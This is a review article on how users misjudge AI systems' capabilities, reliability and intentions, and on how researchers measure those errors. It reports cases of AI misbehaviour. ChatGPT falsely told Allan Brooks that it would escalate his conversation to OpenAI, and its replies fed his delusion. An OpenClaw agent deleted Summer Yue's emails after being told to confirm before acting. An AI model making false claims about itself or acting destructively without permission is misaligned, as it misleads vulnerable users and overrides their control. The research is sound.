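# How users misinterpret AI systems' capabilities and intentions, and whether this is a safety concern

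## What counts as misinterpreting an AI system

People who use an AI system form beliefs about what it can do, how often it is right, whether it understands them and what it is trying to do. Many of these beliefs are wrong. Researchers studied such errors among users of text editors and automated machinery decades before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, made the subject harder because they converse like people, take on almost any topic and change while people are using them. Some users overestimate them and others underestimate them. People disagree about whether such errors belong in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from doing serious harm, and they can't make much progress until it is clear what counts as an error.

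In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that led him to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. After he realised that the replies were feeding a delusion, ChatGPT told him it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that this was false. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the chats. He knew that ChatGPT had no such ability, but he found the messages so convincing that he wrote to the company to ask whether it had gained one, which it had not. A user in distress who believes such a message may wait for help that is not coming.

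A misperception is a user's belief about a deployed system that is false, or more confident than the evidence allows. The deployed system is the whole product the user interacts with, and the trained model is only one part of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly describes the rest. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer adds standing instructions, a record of the conversation, tools such as web search, stores of saved information, filters, and the window the user types into. The product combines the user's message and the other material into one input, and a selection rule picks tokens from the model's probabilities until they form an answer or a command to a tool. The tool's result is then added to the input. Two products can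 share a model and differ in nearly everything a user cares about, so a belief about "AI" in general may be true of only one of them.

### Four objects, two directions

Users can hold beliefs about a deployed system's capability (what it can do at all), its reliability (how often it does it correctly), its understanding or experience, and its intentions or agency (its capacity to pursue goals through its own actions). Believing that a system has agency is different from believing that it has experiences, though the two are easy to confuse. Nobody thinks that a script that empties a folder every night without supervision feels anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) likewise separates users' beliefs about autonomy from their beliefs about sentience. A user can overestimate or underestimate a system on any of the four.

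Overestimating a system's capabilities is the easiest error to find. One participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, said "AI is knowledgeable about everything". Underestimating a system's capabilities is sometimes no safer. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who lists private files in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out, and assumes that an AI coding agent cannot read them. The agent can, so the programmer may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

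Users often misjudge an AI system's reliability by being more confident in it than their evidence supports, even if they believe nothing plainly false. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. Participants found answers more trustworthy when they came with citations, but felt no need to check the citations. Any given answer may well have been right, but participants had little evidence that it was. People also tend to underestimate a system when they encounter its weaknesses first, according to earlier research that Seymour and colleagues cite. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers a mechanism that could explain both errors, in which people form one impression of "the AI" and carry it from task to task. Fluent prose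 can then raise their trust in its facts, and an early mistake can put them off using it for things it does well.

An extreme case of crediting an AI system with too much understanding and experience is Alex Taylor, a man with schizoaffective disorder who, in Nolan's account, reportedly came to believe that he had reached a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software and that the company had then murdered her. As an example of crediting AI with too little, Lin points to policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that generative AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this wording makes such thinking all or nothing, when it is more useful to ask which creative or critical tasks a given system performs, and how dependably. Calling a chatbot conscious can reflect a misperception only if the person believes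 it, and *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that the person may only be endorsing a form of words.

Mistakes about agency are perhaps the most vivid. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, which found that when ChatGPT returns nonsense, people with a computing background tend to see an error and carry on, while novices see an act of the machine's own will and find it uncanny. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, made the opposite mistake to the novices by expecting a tool that would wait for her. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she gave OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks by itself, access to her email and told it to confirm before acting.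 That had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The episode could equally be classed as a mistake about reliability, since she also expected her instruction to hold, and real errors often fit more than one category.

### Distrust, overreliance, misuse and deception

Several neighbouring ideas overlap with misperception, and the literature is not always careful with them.

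Distrust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of another's actions. People can withhold trust without believing anything false. For example, a user may know exactly what a company does with her messages and dislike the product for that reason.

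Overreliance is the behavior of accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision that the person should have kept. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has overrelied, whatever he believed about the code. People's beliefs about a system affect how much they rely on it, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the wish to save time or reduce workload does too. Underreliance is the failure to use output that would have helped.

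"Misuse" has two meanings. In Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of how people use automation, which Ibrahim and colleagues take up, misuse is overreliance and disuse is underreliance. In AI safety, the word usually means deliberate harmful use, such as fraud, and a competent fraudster may understand very well what the system can do.

Whether a user has been deceived depends on where their belief came from. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a label for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its own capabilities, for instance by claiming access to private data or promising confidentiality it cannot guarantee. Researchers can apply that label without deciding whether the chatbot meant to mislead or knowing whether the reader believed the message. A sceptical reader might have dismissed the messages that Brooks received. The programmer with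 the .gitignore file can be wrong without having received a misleading message.

### Two hard cases

Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, knew that ChatGPT makes things up but copied its answers anyway. In May 2025 he used it to find supporting cases for two routine motions and pasted in the results without verifying them. Five citations were false. The firm had warned its attorneys in June 2023 that such output can look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate, and Reeves admitted knowing the firm's policy and not following it. This account comes from *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama called Reeves's conduct "recklessness in the extreme" and sanctioned him and two colleagues.

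Reeves's general belief about ChatGPT was presumably true, so whether he misperceived it depends on what he expected of the citations in front of him. If he thought they were probably sound, he held a false belief about their reliability. If he thought there was a decent chance of a fake and pasted them in anyway, he misperceived nothing, and the fault lay in haste and in how he weighed the risk. The order doesn't settle which is true. This matters in practice because one more warning might correct a bad estimate but would do little for someone who already had the right one. Ibrahim and colleagues treat misaligned trust or expectations as part of what researchers mean by overreliance. Reeves's case is a reason to treat them as a common cause of overreliance instead of part of its definition. The colleagues who were punished with him are a clearer example. William Cranford signed and filed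 the motions and William Lunsford lent his name to them, but neither knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT. They were mistaken about Reeves, and they relied on ChatGPT's output without holding any belief about ChatGPT.

The other hard case is a belief that used to be true. Brooks had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks since 2023. In his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI, he alleges that ChatGPT served him as a tool for nearly two years, then changed without warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that let ChatGPT draw on details from a user's earlier chats. Toronto Life reports that Brooks did not know he was no longer talking to quite the same product.

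If he went on expecting the old product's behaviour, that was a misperception, because a belief is judged against the system the person is using now. He was hardly to blame, but the definition covers false beliefs whether or not the believer is at fault. Such beliefs may be common. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues showing that users often keep their trust in a system after an update has made it worse. Outdated beliefs can also lead people to underestimate a system. In April 2026 SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science were still warning authors that some LLMs give an incomplete picture because their training data stop at a certain date. That was a fair description of the first ChatGPT, but Lin replies that it now depends on whether the particular product looks things up.

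### Mental models and folk theories

A false belief about a system usually comes from a broader mental model, the standard term Sanchez and colleagues use for a person's internal representation of a system. People build this model from use and prior expectations, and they use it to predict what the system will do. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes mental models as partial, evolving and sometimes inaccurate, and links inaccurate ones to both unwarranted scepticism and over-reliance. Seymour and colleagues found that the Copilot users had conflicting models. Some wrote long prompts because they believed that more detailed prompts produce more detailed answers, while others broke their questions into short pieces because they believed that Copilot misses details in long ones.

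A folk theory is an informal, partly true account of how a technology works, such as "it is just autocomplete". Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "mental model", and the difference matters for identifying misinterpretations. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), researchers who collect folk theories care more about what the theories reveal of users' perceptions than about whether they are correct. For example, *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to learn how laypeople explain chatbots to themselves, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) put similar questions to a national sample of 2,301 American adults. Research that measures mental models compares people's predictions with what the system does, and some comparison of this kind is needed to tell a misperception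 from an unusual way of talking.

### Lin's four distinctions and six misconceptions

Lin's paper is the most systematic attempt to sort folk theories of LLMs by what is wrong with them. Lin finds some truth in each of six popular claims and traces the error in each to a distinction the claim blurs. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, so it cannot show how many people hold each theory.

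| Folk theory | What is true in it | The mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "It is just autocomplete" | Training begins with predicting the next token | Dismissing what the whole product can do, especially with tools |
| "It is the average of the internet" | The model learns the patterns of a vast body of text | Taking bland output for a mathematical necessity |
| "It only memorises its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Treating every output as copied text |
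| "It remembers everything about me", or "it remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, while the product may store information elsewhere | Overtrusting apparent learning from chats, or designing as if nothing persists |
| "Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core" | Products do have some removable filters | Assuming that developers can undo the training at no cost |
| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models perform many tasks without a human-like mind | Crediting the model with beliefs and rights, or trivialising its abilities |

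The autocomplete theory fails because it confuses the training objective with the deployed system. Developers train a base model to predict the next token, then train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. When they connect it to tools, its predictions become commands, and the results of those commands become new input. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an older OpenAI model, to genetics databases. GeneGPT still worked by predicting tokens, but it scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

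Users who think a model's restrictions are a removable filter also confuse training with what a developer adds at deployment. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but some of the censorship is in the weights themselves. Outside groups who wanted uncensored answers retrained the model or edited its weights.

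Lin also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any single sample of it. The model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and the product's settings determine how often less likely ones are chosen. Settings that favor likely continuations produce the familiar bland assistant voice. Other settings, or a search procedure that generates and scores many candidates, can reach answers that are rare or absent in the human record. A product that samples its words can also answer the same question differently a minute later, even from identical sources. Many participants in Seymour and colleagues' study mistakenly thought that Copilot would repeat its response as long as its sources had not changed.

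An AI system's memory can be divided into three layers. Parametric memory is what the weights retain from training, in compressed and lossy form. Contextual memory is the text in the current input, which has a size limit. External memory consists of the logs, profiles and documents that the product stores outside the model and feeds back in when they seem relevant. The update that Brooks missed concerned external memory, which can make a chatbot seem to have got to know someone without any change to its weights.

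Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletion of Yue's emails to compaction, in which an agent condenses its input to make room. On this account, the volume of mail was large, and compaction dropped her safety instruction to wait. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says of the same event that the agent "ignored her commands". If Çıtak's account is right, "ignored" is misleading because it suggests defiance, when the agent no longer had the instruction.

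The remaining distinction, between competence and agency, applies to the last row of the table. A system can perform a task well without being a unified subject that has goals and feelings. Users therefore misinterpret a system if they infer a mind from its fluent expressions of sympathy, or infer incompetence from the absence of a mind.

Lin counts both "just autocomplete" and "a mind like ours" as errors. This is the paper's most useful point, because technically minded people often offer the first as a correction to the second. Lin uses "folk" to describe a style of explanation, not the speaker's education, and researchers hold folk theories too. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a careful argument about scale, where training data comes from and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people detached it from that argument and used it as a verdict on everything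 an LLM-based product could do. A questionnaire that accepts "it predicts the next word" as a complete answer would give full marks to people who badly underestimate the product.

The scheme doesn't cover misjudgments about how reliable systems are, though. Five of the six misconceptions concern how systems work, and the sixth concerns what kind of thing they are. Someone could understand all four distinctions and still not know how often a chatbot gets a drug dosage wrong.

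### Calling a belief mistaken when experts disagree

Lin's criterion can identify users' misconceptions about AI systems even though experts disagree about whether machines understand anything. It counts a claim as a misconception when the claim blurs a distinction and also "invites a mistaken inference about the system at issue". The inference can be tested. For example, a user may say "it's just autocomplete" and conclude that a coding agent cannot run a program, read the error message and fix the fault. Watching the agent do this would disprove the conclusion. Another user may think a companion chatbot knows him as a friend does, and wrongly expect it to recall something the product never stored.

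*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes some users who took flattering replies as attempts by the system to persuade them, and others who insisted that it was merely predicting text. A user could test these interpretations by arguing one side of a question and then, after being praised, switching sides. If the system is trying to win the user over to a particular view, it should resist one of the two positions. If training has made it flatter users regardless of their views, it should praise both. A user who expects the wrong response has misperceived the system, whether or not machines can have intentions.

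Some beliefs about an AI system predict nothing about its behavior. A user may think ChatGPT is conscious without expecting it to act any differently, in which case nothing it does could show the belief to be wrong. Lin is somewhat inconsistent on such questions, denying that LLMs have unified beliefs, intentions or consciousness when setting up the model, but leaving open at the end whether they understand or have agency. The other half of the definition still applies to such a user, because a person can be more certain than the evidence allows about an unsettled question. It applies equally to someone who is certain that ChatGPT is not conscious.

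## How mistaken beliefs about an AI system can be measured

Researchers cannot observe users' beliefs about a deployed system directly, so they infer them from what users say about it, what they predict it will do, and what they do with its output. What users say can reveal beliefs that researchers did not think to ask about, but it is often too vague to be true or false. Predictions give the clearest evidence of a mistake, because researchers can compare them with what the system does. Actions matter most for safety, since a false citation does no damage until someone uses it. But people act for many reasons besides belief, so their actions do not reliably show what they believe.

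### What people say

Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, had 18 people think aloud while they tried versions of TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of someone's day into entries. One participant assumed it was necessary to "speak like a computer", a habit carried over from Zoom's transcription feature, although TellTime could follow long, rambling stories. A researcher writing a questionnaire in advance would probably not have thought to ask about that belief, but 18 people are too few to show how common it is.

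*Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) warns that it is hard to measure people's mental models without influencing them. For example, someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot remembers last week's conversation will usually give an answer if a researcher asks, and may go on believing it. The study used open questions, such as whether people would phrase a request as they would to a search engine or to a person. It also asked people to rate their agreement with statements, such as that a chatbot can give only general answers. Ratings are easy to compare across people, but they cover only the beliefs that the researcher wrote down.

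Comparing results across studies is harder. The systematic review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which shares its main title with the workshop paper by Sanchez and colleagues, covers 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI. It found that the type of system and the habits of a research community influenced which method researchers chose more than any theory of what a mental model is. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one particular system, while others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems. Researchers can mark only answers about a particular system right or wrong, because products within a class differ. In the workshop paper, Sanchez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether results from different methods can be meaningfully compared.

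Trust questionnaires are the most common shortcut, but they are poor evidence of what users believe. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured trust by averaging agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale, including one about reliable support and another that read "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". A user who thinks a system is accurate but built to sell her things could get the same middling score as one who thinks it is well-meaning but inaccurate. There is also no correct trust score to compare against, so nobody can say whether 4.4 out of 7 is too much trust in a program that is right 86% of the time.

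Such scores also do not predict behaviour very well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Their answers accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected some kind of subjective rating, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

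Anthropomorphism questionnaires have the same weakness, and people's habit of being polite to AI makes it worse. One of Hoefer's participants began an edit with "oh hey, let's make a change", and another thought of the AI as a friendly little guy in the computer. Both would probably score high on a scale of perceived humanness, but a researcher couldn't tell from either remark what the person expected the calendar to do. Surveys about consciousness are especially prone to this problem.

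*Intentional or Designed?* records brain activity to avoid relying on self-report. It adapts the oddball paradigm, in which an unexpected item interrupts a run of expected ones, to study whether people treat generative AI as having intentions or as following its design. Recording responses as they happen removes errors of memory. But a response to a surprising event shows only that the event violated some expectation, and the researcher still has to work out which one.

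### What people predict

The simplest prediction to ask users for is whether an AI system's answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 questions each, along with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers could then compare these estimates with whether the answers were correct.

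Suppose a user rates 100 answers this way. She is 95% confident in 60 of them, of which 45 are right, and 70% confident in the other 40, of which 25 are right. The system's accuracy is therefore 70%, and her mean confidence is 85%. The most basic measure is the difference between the two:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15

Overconfidence can be measured by subtracting the share of a system's answers that are right from a user's average confidence in them. A negative result means that the user underestimated the system. However, opposite errors cancel in an average. A user who is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, and 60% confident in equally many that are right 80% of the time, has an overconfidence of zero but is wrong about both groups.

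Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

For the first user, ECE is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.625| = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. It equals her overconfidence only because she was too confident in both groups. ECE discards the direction of errors, so readers can't tell from it alone whether people overestimated or underestimated the system.

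Neither number measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who gives 70% to every answer from a system that is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the chance that the user was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half:

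AUC = (pairs where the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The user's 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 15 = 675 pairs, she gave the right answer 95% and the wrong one 70%. In another 1,050, she gave both the same confidence. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (675 + 525) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.57. The treatment of ties matters a lot because she used only two levels of confidence. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero, which would lower her AUC to 0.32 and make her look much worse than guessing.

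An AUC of 0.57 has little practical use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that withholds answers it is unsure of. Even with an AUC of 0.71, typical of models' confidence in their own answers, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

Correcting someone's average confidence does not necessarily improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows this with GPT-4.1's own confidence in 554 decisions. The model was 97% confident on average but right only 53% of the time. Rescaling its confidence reduced the overconfidence from 0.438 to almost zero, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.157, and the AUC, which measures discrimination, fell slightly from 0.644 to 0.623. A general warning that chatbots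 make mistakes might similarly lower a person's confidence in good and bad answers alike.

The choice of questions affects all these figures. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who had learned from everyday use to expect 80% accuracy would be overconfident in the experiment but might be well calibrated outside it. The comparison between groups who saw different explanations is still valid, but the absolute size of the overconfidence doesn't transfer to ordinary use. Each person also rates too few answers for a stable individual ECE. Steyvers and colleagues calculated theirs from the pooled answers of whole groups, so it doesn't describe any particular person.

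Users' confidence in an AI system's answers measures only their beliefs about its reliability, but the same arithmetic works for any belief that can be stated as a forecast. For example, a user can put a probability on "it will remember this tomorrow" or "it will ask before it deletes anything," and the researcher can then observe whether it does.

### What people do with advice

Experiments on reliance mostly ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and let them answer again. The first answer is essential. Without it, a researcher can count how often people end up agreeing with the AI, but that total includes all the questions on which they would have said the same thing anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore counts only disagreements:

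Switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI ÷ questions on which user and AI first disagreed

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way, and the corresponding measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a user guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, the AI answers 30,000, and the user settles on 26,000. The weight given to the AI's advice is then 0.6. It would be 0 if the user had kept the original guess and 1 if the user had adopted the AI's answer.

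Both measures leave out whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by using a pair of ratios:

Relative AI reliance = switches to a correct AI answer ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the user held firm ÷ cases where the user was right and the AI wrong

Suppose the same 100 answers are to yes/no questions that the same user had already tried herself, and that she never abandons an answer when the AI agrees with it.

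| Her first answer | AI's answer | Questions | What she did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | Kept her answer | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 34 | 34 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Held firm in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85 and her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. She switched on 48 of the 60 disagreements, a switch fraction of 0.80, and took most of the advice whether it was good or bad.

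An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's as overreliance, whatever her first answer was. This gives 24 out of 30. She had got ten of those wrong before she saw any advice, and Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because the AI only confirmed her mistake. Researchers have not settled on either method. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance and 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure. Twenty recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI, so even experiments with the same measures may not be comparable.

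Keeping the two ratios separate affects the conclusions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but not that they helped participants reject wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

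Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who used a classifier to help them spot fake hotel reviews. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. In the group where the classifier also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance was 38.87%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance was almost the same. Average trust was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so if the difference in reliance was real, the trust questionnaire did not detect it.

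### Why reliance does not prove a false belief

The user in the table gave up 14 correct answers because the AI contradicted her, but she may not have overestimated it. The AI is right on 70 questions and she is right on 50, and where they disagree, it is right twice as often as she is. If she knew this, and nothing in the AI's answers helped her tell which ones were right, her best policy would be to switch every time they disagreed. She would then have a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score, without holding any false belief about the AI. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should follow whichever party is more accurate when an AI's errors are random and undetectable.

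*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own judgment. It compares this with the level a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. Reliance above that level is overreliance, and reliance below it is underreliance.

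The rational level of reliance depends on whether the user could have noticed the AI's mistakes. If careful reading would have revealed every mistake, a rational person would switch only on the 40 disagreements where the AI was right, a level of 0.67, so the user's 0.80 is overreliance. If the mistakes were undetectable, the rational level is 1.00, and 0.80 is underreliance. A researcher who knows only the user's behavior can't tell whether the user relied on the AI too much or too little.

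The framework also splits the user's losses into two kinds. Suppose again that the mistakes were detectable. A perfect judge would get 90 questions right, missing only the ten that both the user and the AI got wrong. Someone who switches on 48 disagreements could get at most 82. The user got 70, the same as if she had accepted every AI answer. Of the 20 points she could have gained, she lost eight by switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 by switching on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. The two losses may need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is could help those who have misjudged its accuracy, whereas people who know its accuracy but don't examine its answers may need a better reason to do so, or a clearer display.

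The hotel-review experiment shows how easily behaviour can be mistaken for evidence of a belief. Schemmer and colleagues described the low relative AI reliance as a severe share of underreliance. Their classifier was 86% accurate in general, but they deliberately chose 16 reviews of which it got exactly half right. Participants working alone, in the group without highlighted words, were right 55.5% of the time. They mostly kept their own answers, which were slightly more accurate than the AI's on these reviews, so their behaviour doesn't show that they underestimated the AI.

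Appropriate behaviour doesn't prove a true belief either. The user in the example thinks the AI is right 85% of the time when the actual figure is 70%. Both figures are well above her own accuracy of 50%, so correcting her might not change what she does. The correction would matter if she moved on to a subject she knew better.

People's actions can also depend on haste and tolerance for risk, not only on what they believe about a system, as may have been the case for the lawyer Matthew Reeves. Researchers can therefore ask people to rate their confidence in the same output they go on to use. If someone thinks an answer has a 99% chance of being right, and such answers are usually wrong, she has misperceived the system.

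### Long conversations

All these measures assume one question, one piece of advice and one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary use of LLMs violates each part of that assumption. Someone who discusses a career change with a chatbot over 30 messages never reaches a single point at which she accepts or rejects its advice, and its early replies may have shaped how she sees her options. The chatbot's advice may be partly right. If she accepts its argument for one job but chooses another, it is unclear whether she has relied on it. There may also be no agreed right answer about which job she should take, even in hindsight.

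They propose several replacements. Researchers can track how much of the chatbot's material a user adopts from turn to turn. They can also compare the chatbot's text with what the user finally submits, either by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) or by similarity of meaning in each sentence and paragraph. Researchers can also log whether users open the sources, and follow up later to see whether users achieved their goals and how they are doing.

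These methods measure reliance better than they measure belief. A user who checks every sentence and finds nothing to change has the same edit distance as one who never read the text. Outcomes are an even less reliable guide to belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, for a given task, overreliance could mean relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired outcome. By that definition, a woman who follows an LLM's sound interview advice but loses the job to a stronger candidate has overrelied. A good outcome reached by luck would also hide a false belief. Outcome measures seem better suited to detecting harm to users than to identifying their false beliefs.

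Researchers running long studies also have to account for updates like the one that Allan Brooks missed. A researcher who surveys users in March and again in June needs to record which version they were using each time, or they will mistake a change in the product for a change in the users. Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments score each interaction separately and reveal little about how reliance develops.

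### Planted errors and traces in logs

Researchers who plant errors in a chatbot's answers know which claims are false, even in a fairly natural conversation. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a chatbot primed with plausible misinformation. Participants ranked items by their importance for survival, summarised an article and planned a trip. They could check the chatbot's claims using common sense in the first task, the article in the second and web searches in the third. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the false material influenced the final submissions.

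A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting, pauses of three seconds or more and switches to other windows. Liu and colleagues grouped similar sequences of actions and identified five patterns related to overreliance. Participants who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start, move around the page in small, specific steps and edit what they pasted. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, return to the chatbot's replies repeatedly and copy whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions about a false statement, then accepted it anyway. This last pattern may be the most informative about belief, because the log contains signs that participants doubted the statement and then stopped doubting it.

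A company could collect such traces during ordinary use without interrupting anyone, and Liu and colleagues hope they will lead to warnings that appear only when a user seems to need one. The evidence does not yet support this. The researchers set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish, told them to use it, and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who didn't take the task seriously. Participants may therefore have pasted text quickly more because they were short of time than because they trusted it. The same action can also mean different things in different jobs. A programmer may paste a whole function and then test it, which is a sensible way to check code but would look careless in a log that ended at the paste.

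The share of planted errors that people catch also depends on how well the researcher hides them. An absurd date is easier to notice than a slightly wrong one, so a catch rate of 40%, for example, means little until it can be compared with the rate for another group that faced the same errors under different conditions. Planting errors is hard to justify outside the laboratory, since a company can't reasonably put wrong drug doses into real conversations to test whether users notice.

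### Scoring a model by the beliefs it leaves behind

These methods could be combined into a misperception test that measures what people believe about the deployed system after using it, whereas most tests of a model score its answers. A developer could run this test on each version before release.

The test would need answers that can be checked, so most of its questions should be about what the product can or will do. Participants might estimate the chance that a particular answer is right, that the product will recall a detail in a new conversation, that it can contact the company's staff, or that it will ask before deleting a file. The testers would then run the same version many times and record how often each thing happens. Many runs are needed because a product that chooses its words partly at random may behave differently each time. If it asks for permission in 92 runs out of 100,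 a user who is certain that it always will is mistaken. Beliefs about whether the product is conscious can't be checked this way. For those, the test could at most record whether a conversation changed people's certainty without giving them any evidence.

A test of whether a model causes mistaken beliefs would also need a comparison group, because people arrive with beliefs from elsewhere, as did Hoefer's participants who had learned to speak stiffly to Siri. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly distinguishes the mental models people have before they use an AI from the ones they form through experience. Testers could randomly assign people to talk to one of two models or to have no conversation at all, and compare their forecasts afterwards. Questioning everyone beforehand as well would show how individuals changed, but the questions might themselves influence people's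 beliefs, so some participants should answer only at the end.

A single score would be easy to misread. If users expect 85% accuracy and a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 85%, their overconfidence disappears even though they have learned nothing. With the original model, adding "I may be wrong" to every answer might lower average confidence to 70% without helping users spot mistakes. Testers would therefore have to report accuracy, overconfidence and AUC together. They would also have to give some errors more weight, since believing that a chatbot has alerted a human to an emergency is far more dangerous than overrating its spelling. Finally, they would need to keep some questions secret, because a developer who knew the full list could train a model to include a disclaimer that it cannot contact staff, and leave users just as wrong about everything not on the list.

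Each of the 77 participants in Liu and colleagues' study spent about an hour and a half on it, and repeating that for every version of an AI system would be slow. Another language model could play the user, read the conversation and fill in the forecasts, but its answers may not match people's. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs assume people are more rational than they are, in which case simulated users would make too few mistakes. A model playing a novice has also learned a great deal about chatbots from its training, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' confidence did, so a simulated user might notice errors that a person would miss.

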